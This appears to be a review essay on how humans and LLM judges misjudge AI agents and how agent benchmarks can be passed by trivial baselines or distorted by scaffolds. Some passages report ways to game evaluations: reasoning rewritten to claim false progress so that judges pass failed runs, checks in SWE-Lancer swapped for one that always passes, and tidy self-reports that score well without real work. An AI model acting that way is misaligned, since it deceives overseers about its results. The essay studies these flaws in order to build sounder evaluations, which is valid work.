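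Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a therapist because a therapist can act as if he knows almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. ELIZA's users likewise supplied the purpose behind its replies. Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him build the program for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. People now call this tendency to read understanding into a program's words the *ELIZA effect*. The secretary's story is only an anecdote, but it suggests that people can do this even when they know how the program was built.

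*Vehicles* (1984), by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, helps explain why such mistakes are hard to avoid. The book describes imaginary carts with a light sensor and a motor on each side. If each sensor drives the motor on the opposite side, a light on the left speeds up the right wheel. The cart turns towards the light and accelerates as it gets closer, which looks like an attack. If each sensor drives the motor on its own side, the cart turns away from the light and seems afraid.

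Anyone who knows how one of Braitenberg's carts is wired can predict what it will do, but working out the wiring from the movements is harder because many different designs would produce the same movements. Braitenberg called this the law of "uphill analysis and downhill invention", and added that people who analyse a mechanism from outside tend to overestimate its complexity. His carts are thought experiments, so they show that the inference is difficult but not how often people get it wrong.

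West (2009), in *Intelligent Mistakes*, recalls programming the computer opponent for a commercial snooker game. The program potted the most valuable ball it could. Good human players also think about where the white ball will stop, because that decides how hard the next shot will be. West's program never calculated this, yet his client complained that it played too well. In a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *The AI's Too Good*, West explains that the program could pot a ball from anywhere, so every position suited it equally well. A person could only keep potting balls like that by planning ahead, so observers assumed that the program did too.

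### False credit and missed ability

The snooker client saw an ability that wasn't there. Some *Halo* players made the opposite mistake when they took a deliberate pause for a bug, as did others who never linked the grunts' panic to the elite's death. Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 6.2*, a blog post on game characters, points out that a player who sees only a character's movements may assume its program is as simple as any other game's. In his view, the dialogue in *F.E.A.R.* avoided this by revealing some of what the program was doing.

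An observer can make fewer errors of one kind just by making more of the other. Someone who calls every agent a planner, for example, will never miss one but will wrongly credit every agent that doesn't plan. An average rating of intelligence can't show whether observers have become better at telling planners from non-planners or only more generous. To measure that, a study has to include both successes and failures and count the two kinds of error separately.

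In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied how written explanations affect people's trust in a model's answers. They showed 125 high school graduates eight difficult maths and science problems each, with answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Half the answers were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to check the answer, and they earned a bonus for each correct judgement. One group saw only the answers. The other four groups also saw, respectively, the model's reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, and arguments on both sides.

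According to the abstract, reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, but the detailed results are more favourable to explanations. The third column below is calculated from the paper's published figures for the other two.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
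| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by about 2, so most of the extra trust was deserved. An argument for the answer did slightly more harm. Arguments on both sides lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about 6 points, compared with 1 point for the summary, but people who saw them were no more accurate overall than people who saw the full reasoning. With 25 people in each group, differences of a few points could easily be chance. *LLM4Trust* (2026) also found that 20 volunteers judging how far to trust someone or something were 29% more accurate and 25% more confident with a model's explanations.

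*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether 80 university graduates could understand from a model's written reasoning how it reached its answer. The researchers took reasoning that two models had written for simple arithmetic problems, deleted one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it depended on the deleted one. Participants had to pick which of four candidate sentences the later one depended on. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

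In one question, participants had to pick the earlier sentence that led to "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because deleting it changed what the model wrote. A reader would naturally pick the earlier sentence that mentions the 60 meters. The test is strict, because deleting a fact may have no effect if the model can still read it in the original problem. Participants couldn't reconstruct how one sentence led to another, but they might still judge correctly whether the model can do arithmetic.

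### When the observer is a model

Developers often have another language model, called a *judge*, read the record of an agent's run and decide whether it succeeded. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested nine such judges on 800 runs by agents using websites. The experimenters rewrote only the agent's reasoning and left the actions and screenshots as they were. A more confident tone alone typically raised the share of failed runs that judges passed by 5 to 10 percentage points. False claims of progress raised it more, by 20 to 30 points for some judges. Warning the judges not to trust the reasoning helped but didn't solve the problem.

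Withholding the reasoning altogether caused the opposite error. The judges recognised fewer real successes, up to 13 points fewer for one model, probably because a bare list of clicks is hard to interpret. *Gaming the Judge* concludes that the remedies it tried mostly made judges stricter without making them better at telling success from failure. The judges date from 2024 and 2025. Another model supplied some of the verdicts treated as correct, and the experimenters validated these against human verdicts.

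An agent can mislead observers without trying to. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that ordinary plausible explanations shifted the verdicts of models grading answers about images about as much as deliberate persuasion did, with the image, question and answer unchanged. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists other weaknesses of judges that compare agent runs, including a preference for the longer run even when the extra steps add nothing.

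Some newer judges can use tools and inspect the files or website themselves. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) points out that earlier studies of these judges measured only overall accuracy, which leaves open whether access to the evidence removes the judges' biases.

### Evaluators who have the logs

A trained evaluator with a log has several advantages over someone playing *Halo*. Laird and Duchi used recordings because they had found that people judge poorly while taking part in military simulations. Participants are busy with their own task and see only what happens in front of them. An evaluator can stop, go back and check what the agent knew at each step. Experience probably helps too, since the only judge in the *Quake* study who identified every player correctly was the one who knew the game best. So the size of the effect in Bungie's playtests is a poor guide to how badly evaluators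 will be misled.

Logs don't settle every question, however. In Im's *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two people independently labelled 120 runs of customer-service agents, then went through rounds of recalibration and adjudication to reach their final labels. Logs also contain pages of fluent text about what the agent is supposedly thinking, which most game characters never produced. That text can influence a reader whether or not it drives the agent's actions.

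Observers' judgments also depend on which runs they see. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), people trained an agent and decided whether to let it act for them. Those who saw demonstrations picked to bring out contrasts trained agents that scored 9.77 on average, against 9.02 for those who saw random demonstrations. The first group also seemed better at deciding when to rely on the agent. A company that publishes only its agent's most impressive runs gives readers much less information for judging the agent.

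None of these experiments measured how often trained human evaluators misjudge an agent from its full logs. Evaluators have good reason to expect both kinds of error, but no figure for how common either is. The risk of error also depends on what they are trying to judge. The reservation database shows whether an agent booked a flight, however fluent the agent is, but not whether it planned the booking. An evaluator has to infer that from the agent's behaviour, as Braitenberg's observer does with the carts.

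## What agents that do nothing, act at random or replay a script can score

An evaluator can check how much planning a test requires without interpreting anyone's behaviour, by running an agent that certainly doesn't plan. A *trivial agent* has no ability relevant to the task. It returns an empty reply, picks actions at random or plays back a fixed script. If it passes a task, then passing that task doesn't require planning, and another agent's success on it isn't evidence of planning either. (The rule-based program on ComtradeBench is a different case, because its authors had written the necessary skills into it.)

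A language model's results should be compared with a trivial agent's task by task. Suppose each passes 40% of the tasks in a test. If they passed the same tasks, the model's score is no evidence of competence, but if they passed different ones, it may be considerable evidence.

### Doing nothing

τ-bench tests agents on customer service. The agent chats with a simulated customer, looks things up in a database and has to follow the company's rules. Afterwards the scorer compares the database with the state it ought to be in, and for some tasks it also searches the agent's messages for required text.

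Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tried an agent that returned an empty response and stopped. It passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, where an agent built on GPT-4o had passed 35%.

The benchmark's designers deliberately included some impossible requests, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the booking, sees the fare rules and declines, which leaves the database unchanged. An empty reply also leaves it unchanged, and since these tasks required no particular text, the scorer gave both the same result. An agent that printed the whole database did slightly better, at 40% and 9.6%, because a few tasks only checked whether the reply contained a certain string. Repeating the test wouldn't expose the empty-reply agent or the database-printing one, since both do the same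 thing every time.

Published scores are hard to interpret when empty replies can pass 38% of the tasks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports results for 14 model configurations on 50 airline tasks, all with the same scaffold. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54%, but GPT-5 passed 30%, OpenAI's o3 20% and DeepSeek R1 10%, which are all lower than the score for empty replies. On 50 tasks, 38% is 19 tasks and 54% is 27. So Opus 4.1 must have passed at least eight tasks that an empty reply would fail, but the score alone can't show whether it passed more than eight.

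This doesn't show that GPT-5 is worse at customer service than an agent that ignores the customer. An agent that tries to help can make a change it shouldn't, which an agent that sends empty replies never does. Some of the answer keys were also wrong, so the original test could mark correct work as a failure as well as give credit for doing nothing. The same leaderboard has a page, *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, for a subset of 26 tasks that excludes those with faults such as a wrong passenger detail in the key, or a key that requires cancelling a flight when the airline's policy forbids it.

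### Two conditions for a valid test

Zhu and colleagues set out two conditions that a test of agents should meet:

- *Task validity*: an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability that the test is meant to measure.
- *Outcome validity*: the scorer reports success if and only if the agent has solved the task.

It isn't obvious whether τ-bench failed on task validity or outcome validity. If solving an impossible task only means leaving the database alone, an agent can do it with an empty reply and no knowledge of airline tickets, so task validity fails. If solving it means recognising that the request is impossible and telling the customer, the scorer was wrong to pass the empty reply, so outcome validity fails. The paper's main text treats the fault as a failure of task validity, but its detailed assessment lists it under outcome validity, and the website of Zhu and colleagues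 gives τ-bench full marks for task validity.

Either way, the scorer can check for something that an empty reply lacks, such as a message telling the customer why the ticket can't be refunded. Dropping the impossible requests would also remove the flaw, but then the test would no longer cover refusals, which are part of the job. Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026) built such a check into *MultiVerse*, which tests agents on tasks in simulated versions of services such as Gmail and Slack. A language model compares the agent's final message with a reference answer, even when the database shouldn't change. An agent that did nothing passed 0 of 397 tasks. This check makes scoring depend partly on a language model's judgment, which can be wrong.

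The flaw persisted in τ-bench's successor, τ²-bench. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, examined 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench and found 23 airline tasks on which doing nothing still earned full marks. A third version revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks, according to *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), so the 38% may not apply to it.

Zhu and colleagues turned their conditions into the *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, a list of 43 items for people who build or use such tests. Some items cover the environment, such as clearing leftover files between runs and keeping the answers out of the agent's reach, and others cover the scorer, such as preventing an agent from passing by guessing or by listing every possible answer. To meet one item, developers must publish a trivial agent's score. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular benchmarks and gave only GAIA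 credit for this item. Its trivial agent was a search engine. When Yang and colleagues applied the checklist to MultiVerse and five similar benchmarks in 2026, only MultiVerse met the item.

### Acting at random

A random agent's chances depend heavily on how many choices the environment offers. If a task has *d* steps, the agent has *b* possible actions at each step, and only one sequence works, a random agent succeeds on a single try with probability

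*p* = 1 / *b*^*d*

With four actions and seven steps, that is 1 in 4⁷, or 1 in 16,384. Suppose the interface hides two of the four actions at each step because they would be useless there. The chance rises to 1 in 2⁷, or 1 in 128. Over *n* independent tries, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

An agent that acts at random and has a 1 in 128 chance of success on each try has about a 32% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty tries. If the odds are 1 in 16,384, that chance falls to 0.3%. Anyone who saw only a successful run would see seven correct decisions in a row, even though the agent made them at random. Real tasks are often easier than this, because several routes may work and an agent can usually undo a mistake.

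"Random" also needs a definition. An agent that types random letters will almost never produce a command that the software accepts, so readers learn very little from its score of zero. The random agent in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) picks only among valid actions and ignores the task instructions. In one setting, two agents must each give the right final answer. Each has a 25% chance of doing so, so the expected success rate is 0.25², or 6.25%. Publishing that figure lets readers see how far above chance a model scores.

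### Menus in text games

In a text adventure, the player reads a description of a place and types commands such as "open mailbox". *Towards Solving Text-based Games by Producing Adaptive Action Spaces* (2018) notes that human players usually get no list of commands, and that learning to phrase valid ones is a large part of the game. *Language Decision Transformers with Exponential Tilt for Interactive Text Environments* (2023) gives a typical vocabulary of about 2,000 words and a maximum command length of four words, which allows 2,000⁴, or 16 trillion, possible commands.

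Jericho, a popular collection of these games for AI research, can give the agent a list of the commands that would do something at that moment. According to *Interactive Fiction Games* (2019), which introduced Jericho, the software saves the game, fills in templates such as "put ___ in ___" with the objects at hand, tries each resulting command, checks whether the game world changed, and restores the saved game after each trial. The software has therefore already looked one step ahead for the agent. The agent still has to choose a command, but a random agent has a one-in-ten chance of picking any particular command from a list of ten.

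Jericho's makers openly called the list a handicap, in the golfing sense of help for a weaker player. Some later researchers gave agents more help. *Multi-Stage Episodic Control for Strategic Exploration in Text Games* (2022) reports that the list lacked commands needed in some games, so the researchers added them by hand from published walkthroughs. The list is also hard to reproduce outside a game. *A Minimal Approach for Natural Language Action Space in Text-based Games* (2023) notes that making the list requires simulating thousands of actions at every step, and that a real robot could break itself by trying out actions.

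*Keep CALM and Explore* (2020) used a language model to suggest commands instead of relying on the list. Its agent averaged 9.4% of the available score over 28 Jericho games, against 1.8% for a random agent, and on 8 of the games it beat agents that had the list. Those agents also differed from it in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the list.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) provides a cleaner comparison, though on noughts and crosses. Researchers fine-tuned a model to play with and without a list of legal moves. Its average reward per game was 0.75 with the list and 0.45 without. The list names the empty squares but doesn't show which of them wins. The paper concludes that the model could choose well among legal moves but struggled to work out which moves were legal. An evaluator testing strategy could therefore reasonably keep the list, since removing it would hide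 some of the model's ability.

The list of valid actions sometimes gives away the answer. ALFWorld is a simulated household, described in text, where an agent has to find objects and do things with them. According to *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026), a routine can solve it by searching the furniture in a fixed order, provided it can tell whether each piece holds the object it needs. The list of valid actions reveals this. If "take mug from desk" is on the list, the mug must be on the desk, and the agent needn't read the room's description. The fixed order works partly because ALFWorld's rooms are so alike, so the routine would do worse in a less regular environment.

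Agents still get some help without the list. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) runs ALFWorld with and without it, and the prompt for the version without it still includes forms such as "heat (object) with (receptacle)". An agent that has to warm an egg can see from this that it can heat things and that it needs an appliance to do so.

### A game as a map of states

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without words or instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which made the games, wanted to be sure that nobody could win by pressing keys at random. Its paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how the developers checked this.

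Their software treats a level as a graph, where each node is a state of the game and each arrow is an action that leads from one state to another. The software starts at the opening state, tries the valid actions, and adds each new state it reaches. If different sequences of moves lead to the same state, it uses one node for that state, which keeps the graph much smaller than a list of all possible games. It stops when it has covered every reachable state or reached a limit on time or size.

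One can use such a graph to calculate a random player's chance of winning without playing thousands of games. A winning state counts as 1 and a losing state as 0. If the player picks every action with equal probability, its chance of winning from any other state is the average of its chances from the states those actions lead to. If parts of the graph are unexplored, counting them all as losses gives a lower bound on the chance of winning, and counting them all as wins gives an upper bound.

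The developers' limit was that a random player should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. The paper illustrates the method with the first level of a game called ls20, where a random player's chance of winning is exactly 1 in 355, or 28 times the limit. That gives the player an even chance of winning within about 246 attempts, compared with roughly 6,900 at the limit.

The paper doesn't reconcile the two figures, but elsewhere it gives a likely explanation. The first level of every game is a deliberately easy tutorial, and the developers accept that random agents will sometimes beat it. Their long test, a million random steps, requires only that the later levels stay unbeaten. The limit of 1 in 10,000 probably applies only to those levels too, although the paper states it for "a level" without exception. A shorter test, of up to 50,000 random steps, is harder to reconcile with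 ls20, because the paper says this test confirms that random play beats no level at all. If an attempt at ls20's first level lasted 100 steps, for example, 50,000 steps would allow 500 attempts, and the chance of at least one win would be about three in four. Presumably this test exempts tutorials as well.

The exemption distorts the final scores only slightly. In a game with five levels, the first level, a tutorial, is worth a fifteenth of the marks, and the score for each level falls with the square of the number of moves. A random agent that took ten times as many moves as a person to finish the tutorial would earn 1% of that fifteenth, or less than a thousandth of the game's marks.

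### Replaying a script

The foundation also released a program that scores 100% on all 25 of its public games by replaying the moves of people who had worked out how to win. The program contains no model and doesn't need to read the screen, because the games respond to the same moves in the same way every time.

The foundation published the program to show that a score on the public games does not measure intelligence, and it keeps such scores off its official leaderboard. It tests models on two private sets of 55 games each, and outsiders have no recordings of these games to replay.

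Researchers can also compare an agent's score with what a script would earn. *TALES* (2025), a collection of text-game tests, lists the share of the available score an agent would get in each Jericho game by following the supplied walkthrough for a given number of steps. Fifty steps earn full marks in Acorn Court, a short game, but only 5% in Anchorhead, where it takes 1,000 steps to reach 99%. A low score in Anchorhead after 50 steps may therefore only mean that the evaluator stopped the run early.

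A script can also score well by tampering with the checks. SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming jobs, kept its checks in a password-protected archive on a disk that the agent could write to. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could replace files in the archive without the password. It could score 100% without doing any of the jobs by swapping the real checks for one that always passes.

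AI researchers had encountered the problem of replay earlier, in games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977. The Arcade Learning Environment, which Marc Bellemare and colleagues described in 2013, let programs play these games and became a standard test of learning. The console had no source of true randomness. Hausknecht and Stone explained in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (2015) that some games compensated by generating a new pseudorandom number on every frame, even during the title screen. People press start at different moments, so their games went differently, but a program that always starts on the same frame gets the same game every time.

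Bellemare and his colleagues tested an agent called the Brute, which tried sequences of actions, remembered those that scored well, and repeated them. It did well at many games without learning anything general about how to play them. An early remedy made the agent wait a random number of frames, up to about thirty, before it started. This left only about thirty possible starting points, and the game was as predictable as before after each one.

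*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado et al., 2018) proposed a better remedy, *sticky actions*. On each frame, the game has a 25% chance of ignoring the agent's new action and repeating the previous one. If a script changes action 20 times, the chance that every change takes effect on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Many of the delays are harmless, but once one matters, the rest of the script no longer fits the game. The Brute's scores fell sharply under sticky actions, while agents that responded to the screen coped better. The remedy only catches fixed scripts, because a reactive policy can carry on from the new situation.

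### Agents that can't see

Another kind of baseline removes the agent's view of its surroundings. In a test called Embodied Question Answering, an agent starts somewhere in a simulated house and has to answer a question such as what colour the car is, which is supposed to require finding the car first. In *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018), Anand and colleagues trained a simple program on the questions and answers alone. Without seeing the house, it matched or beat the best published agents except when those agents started very close to the object. The program could often predict the answer from the wording of the question.

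In *Shifting the Baseline* (2019), Thomason, Gordon and Bisk similarly withheld either the images or the language from agents in three tests of navigation and question answering. These agents scored up to 29 percentage points higher than the baselines that the tests' makers had published, which were mostly random guesses or the most common answer. An agent that gets no images isn't as trivial as an empty reply, because it has learned from examples. But it can't have learned to act on what it sees, so its score shows how much of the test doesn't require seeing.

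### When trivial agents score badly

A low score for a trivial agent shows that one simple strategy fails, but others may still pass. The fixed search routine succeeds at ALFWorld, for example, even though a random agent may fail. Evaluators who want to show that a task requires planning also need to test reactive policies on it, and they may still not think of the best simple policy.

The scorer can also be faulty. Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested τ²-bench's scorer with near-misses, which were correct solutions with one step removed or one value slightly changed. On 33 of the 146 tasks, the scorer rejected an agent that did nothing but accepted at least one near-miss, and it caught an average of only 53% of the near-misses for each of those tasks. The scorer passed every check on 89 tasks.

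MultiVerse shows how an agent can pass by guessing even where doing nothing scores zero. In some of its tasks, the user has left out a detail, such as which playlist to use, and the agent is supposed to ask. Yang and colleagues found 248 successful attempts in which the agent never got a reply from the user. In 64 of them, the agent had found evidence in the user's files that pointed to the right choice, which is a real skill. In 169, it had picked one of several options that the files gave no reason to prefer, and its pick happened to match the answer key. On the playlist task, all 45 successful attempts chose the same playlist, whose title sounded like house music. All 45 would have failed if the answer key had named a different one.

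## Experiments that change the scaffold and keep the model

Trivial agents show how little ability a test may require, but they can't show how much of a working agent's score comes from its scaffold, the software around the model. To measure that, researchers change the scaffold and keep the model, tasks and scorer the same. The most detailed experiment of this kind is the audit of ComtradeBench by Zhang, Motaali and colleagues. Several of them had built the test, and its scaffold, scorer and leaderboard existed before they suspected a problem.

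### What the scaffold decided

ComtradeBench gives the agent three tools. One returns the task, one fetches a page of trade records, and one submits the cleaned records with a description and a log. The data service returns errors and duplicates, and it also mixes in rows of totals, which don't belong in the final file.

On the public leaderboard, ordinary code made all the decisions that such a service requires, including the decision to drop the totals. The model only filled in blanks in a template, such as which query to run, so a program with no language model could almost match Kimi and Claude.

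The researchers ran two unrelated open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.3-70B, on a task with many pages. They used several *seeds*, numbers that fix the random elements of a run so that every model meets the same faults. These two models also got identical scores for every seed, although Llama is ten times the size of Qwen.

The original scorer helped hide this. It judged correctness by comparing the number of records submitted with the number the agent said it had submitted, and it gave marks for robustness if the log mentioned a retry. An empty file with a tidy description and log scored 0.648 out of 1, compared with 0.987 for the true records. When the researchers attached a contradictory description to the true records, the score fell by 0.398.

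They replaced this scorer with one based on ground truth. The test generates its data from the seed, so they knew exactly which records an agent should submit. Their measure, *F*₁, combines precision (*P*), the share of submitted records that are right, with recall (*R*), the share of the right records that the agent submitted:

*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

GPT-5, for example, submitted only correct records on a task where page contents kept shifting, but it missed a third of the records it should have found. It scored 0.80 (*P* = 1, *R* = 0.67).

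### Three levels of help

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues then defined three versions of the scaffold:

- **L0**: the scaffold makes every decision, as on the public leaderboard.
- **L1**: the scaffold handles the paging and writes the final file. The model decides only whether to retry or skip a page after an error.
- **L2**: the model makes every decision, and must also write out the cleaned records and submit them.

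Seven models attempted the task with duplicate records at L0 and at L2, with five seeds each. Both the old and the new scorer graded every run, which gives a two-by-two experiment that varies the scaffold (old or new) and the scorer.

| Model | Scaffold | Ground truth | Original scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the seven models | L0 | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| Claude Fable 5 | L2 | 1.000 | 0.902 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | L2 | 1.000 | 0.948 |
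| GPT-5 | L2 | 1.000 | 0.768 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | L2 | 1.000 | 0.781 |
| GPT-4o | L2 | 0.400 | 0.614 |
| GPT-4o-mini | L2 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | L2 | 0.000 | 0.523 |

At L0, all seven models submitted exactly the same data for every seed, so a better scorer alone still gave them all the same mark. Changing only the scaffold separated the models, but the original scorer then graded them badly. It gave Llama more than half marks for submissions that were entirely wrong, and gave four models with perfect submissions between 0.768 and 0.948. Only changing both the scaffold and the scorer produced a believable spread, from 0 to 1.

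Still, a company that only wanted clean trade data could use the L0 scaffold with the cheapest of the seven models and get every record right on this task.

A larger run at L2, with eight models, five tasks and ten seeds for each, had similar results. Claude Fable 5 averaged 0.974. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged between 0.92 and 0.94, GPT-4o averaged 0.805, and Llama and Qwen scored zero throughout.

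### Which decisions the model must make

The audit states its argument as two propositions about *S*(*m*, *c*, *j*), the score of model *m* with scaffold *c* and scorer *j*.

The first describes the leaderboard. Suppose a scaffold *c*₀ makes every decision on which success depends, and a scorer *j*₀ looks only at the form of the submission and the agent's own report. Then

*S*(*m*₁, *c*₀, *j*₀) = *S*(*m*₂, *c*₀, *j*₀)

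for any two models that fill in the template equally well. No analysis of such a leaderboard can recover a difference between the models, however many of them it lists.

The second proposition reverses the assumptions. Suppose the model makes every decision on which success depends, and the scorer always gives better work a higher mark. If two models then get different scores on the same seed,

*S*(*m*₁, *c*, *j*) ≠ *S*(*m*₂, *c*, *j*),

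they must have behaved differently. This is a claim about behaviour, and it stops well short of planning. A model that works out what a retry will cost and a model that retries out of habit will often do the same thing and get the same mark. Models also choose their words partly at random, so a difference in one run may not recur in the next.

From these propositions the researchers derive a condition that anyone can check before reading a score as a fact about a model:

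*D*_claimed ⊆ *D*_model

*D*_claimed is the set of decisions that a paper says its test measures, and *D*_model is the set that the scaffold leaves to the model. Every decision in the first set must also be in the second. If ComtradeBench says that it tests recovery from errors, the model has to be the one that recovers. When a test fails this condition, it can be changed to leave the missing decisions to the model, or its score can be described as a result for the whole agent.

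A decision given to the model tests how well it chooses only if the choice varies and affects the result. With *A* for the choice and *Y* for the result, the audit requires Var(*A*) > 0, meaning that agents don't all choose the same thing, and E[*Y* | *A* = *a*₁] ≠ E[*Y* | *A* = *a*₂], meaning that at least two choices lead to different results on average. L1 failed the first requirement. Models could skip a page after an error, but none did in 120 runs, so L1 didn't measure how well they choose between retrying and skipping.

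A follow-up experiment, which failed in a different way, limited the number of requests an agent could make and tightened the limit partway through some runs. The strictest version left five requests for five pages, so the agent lost a page with each error whether it retried or skipped. Three models did worse when the limit tightened, but the loss came from the arithmetic of the limit rather than from poor judgement under pressure. A simple program that always retried lost even more than they did. With four spare requests, the agent had room to retry, and the choice between retrying and skipping again made almost no difference. That choice could distinguish good judgement from bad only at limits between those extremes.

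### When removing help misleads

Llama seems able to cope with a faulty data service, despite its zeros at L2. At L1 it fetched about 83% of the records, as many as any model could get from that service. In the larger run at L2, it fetched rows but then submitted an empty file, and Qwen never made a valid submission. Both had failed to copy every record into a single tool request. L0 had hidden their weaknesses, and the L2 score didn't distinguish trouble with the faulty service from trouble copying the records.

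On a longer task, no model could return all the records required. There were 750, each about 54 tokens long (tokens are the pieces of words that models read and write), so a full answer needed roughly 40,000 tokens. The researchers had allowed 6,000 for some models and 12,000 for others, which limited even a perfect agent to a score of 0.26 or 0.46. Claude Fable 5, the leader elsewhere, scored 0.043. Someone who hadn't calculated the length of a full answer might have concluded that the model couldn't tell a total from a record. The researchers noticed the problem and left the task out of their main results.

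This also makes GPT-4o's failures on the duplicates task look a little more excusable. In the 16 failed runs described earlier, it kept asking for page 0, which didn't exist. GPT-4o was wrong to persist, but the service's error message marked the request as worth retrying, exactly as it did for a temporary fault.

The evidence is also narrow. ComtradeBench covers one kind of work, and the two-by-two experiment used one task and five seeds per cell. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues moved decisions from scaffold to model only on ComtradeBench. They also examined the scorers of nine benchmarks and found that only ComtradeBench mainly graded form and self-reports. They have no similar count for scaffolds, so their work doesn't show how many leaderboards resemble L0.

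### Swapping one scaffold for another

Most other researchers replace the whole scaffold and measure how much the score changes. This is easier than reassigning decisions one at a time, but it doesn't show which part of the scaffold caused the change.

τ-bench comes with four scaffolds, which differ in how the model expresses its actions and in how they treat mistakes. One ends the run if the model writes a malformed tool request, while another, called ReAct, forgives the same error. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran three models with all four scaffolds on 15 retail tasks. GPT-4o scored 0.667 with the strict scaffold and 0.400 with ReAct, a drop of 0.267, or four tasks. With one scaffold it tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 for first place, and with ReAct it came last.

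None of the three models showed a statistically significant difference between its best and worst scaffold. When the researchers reran Sonnet with the strict scaffold and changed nothing, it passed two more tasks, which raised its score from 0.733 to 0.867. This chance variation was half the size of the largest scaffold effect.

A scaffold can even supply answers. One of τ-bench's four scaffolds shows the model worked examples. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found that the official examples overlapped with the test's own tasks, and excluded that scaffold from its analysis. The file it identified was for airline tasks, so the overlap may not have affected the retail scores above.

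Larger gaps appear on software problems. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that the scaffold often matters more than the model, and they cite results from SWE-bench Pro, a set of long programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% with a standard scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Six leading models, all run with SEAL, differed by only 4.9 points. The figures come from a leaderboard published by Morph, a software vendor. SEAL is a general scaffold, while Anthropic built Claude Code around its own models, so the 9.5-point gap is weak evidence of what a typical change of scaffold would do.

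*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* covers 21,730 runs with nine models and nine benchmarks. On a set of 50 software-repair tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 68% with SWE-agent, a scaffold designed for such work, and 34% with a general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 passed 46% and 12%. Sonnet led by 22 points with either scaffold, but each model scored 34 points lower with the general-purpose one. The choice of scaffold therefore did not affect which model ranked higher, but it greatly changed how capable GPT-5 appeared to be at repairing software.

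Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, reanalysed this leaderboard's data with that distinction in mind. They estimated how reliably each benchmark ranks models, on a scale where 1 means that the ranking contains no noise:

reliability = *M* / (*M* + *T*/*t* + *C*/*s* + *E*/(*ts*))

*M* is the variation between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. *T* is the variation from some models suiting particular tasks, and *C* is the variation from some models suiting particular scaffolds. *E* is the remaining variation, *t* is the number of tasks and *s* is the number of scaffolds. The formula leaves out any effect a scaffold has equally on every model's score, because such an effect doesn't change the ranking.

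The reliability of the rankings was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete agents, each a model with its scaffold, but only between 0.148 and 0.841 for the models themselves, depending on the benchmark. More tasks would barely help, because the terms with *t* vanish as *t* grows but *C*/*s* remains. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds from which to estimate *C*.

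### Why grids of models and scaffolds disagree

A fairer comparison runs every model with every scaffold. Researchers who have done this reach strikingly different conclusions about which matters more.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran three models with each of three scaffolds on 100 software-repair tasks, twice each. The simplest scaffold had no retries, no checks and no way to shorten a long history. The fullest one checked each step, watched for repeated actions and could return to an earlier saved state. Moving from the simplest to the fullest raised GLM-5.1's score from 52.5% to 65.5%, and raised the scores of GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 by 8.5 points each. With any one scaffold, the three models were at most 5 points apart. The variance due to scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance due to models.

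Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) found almost the reverse in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They built Corral, a set of simulated and real laboratory environments in eight scientific fields, and ran more than 25,000 trials with three models and two scaffolds. They also quizzed each model separately on the reasoning each field requires. In their statistical model of success, reasoning ability on the quiz accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the field and breadth of the problem for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

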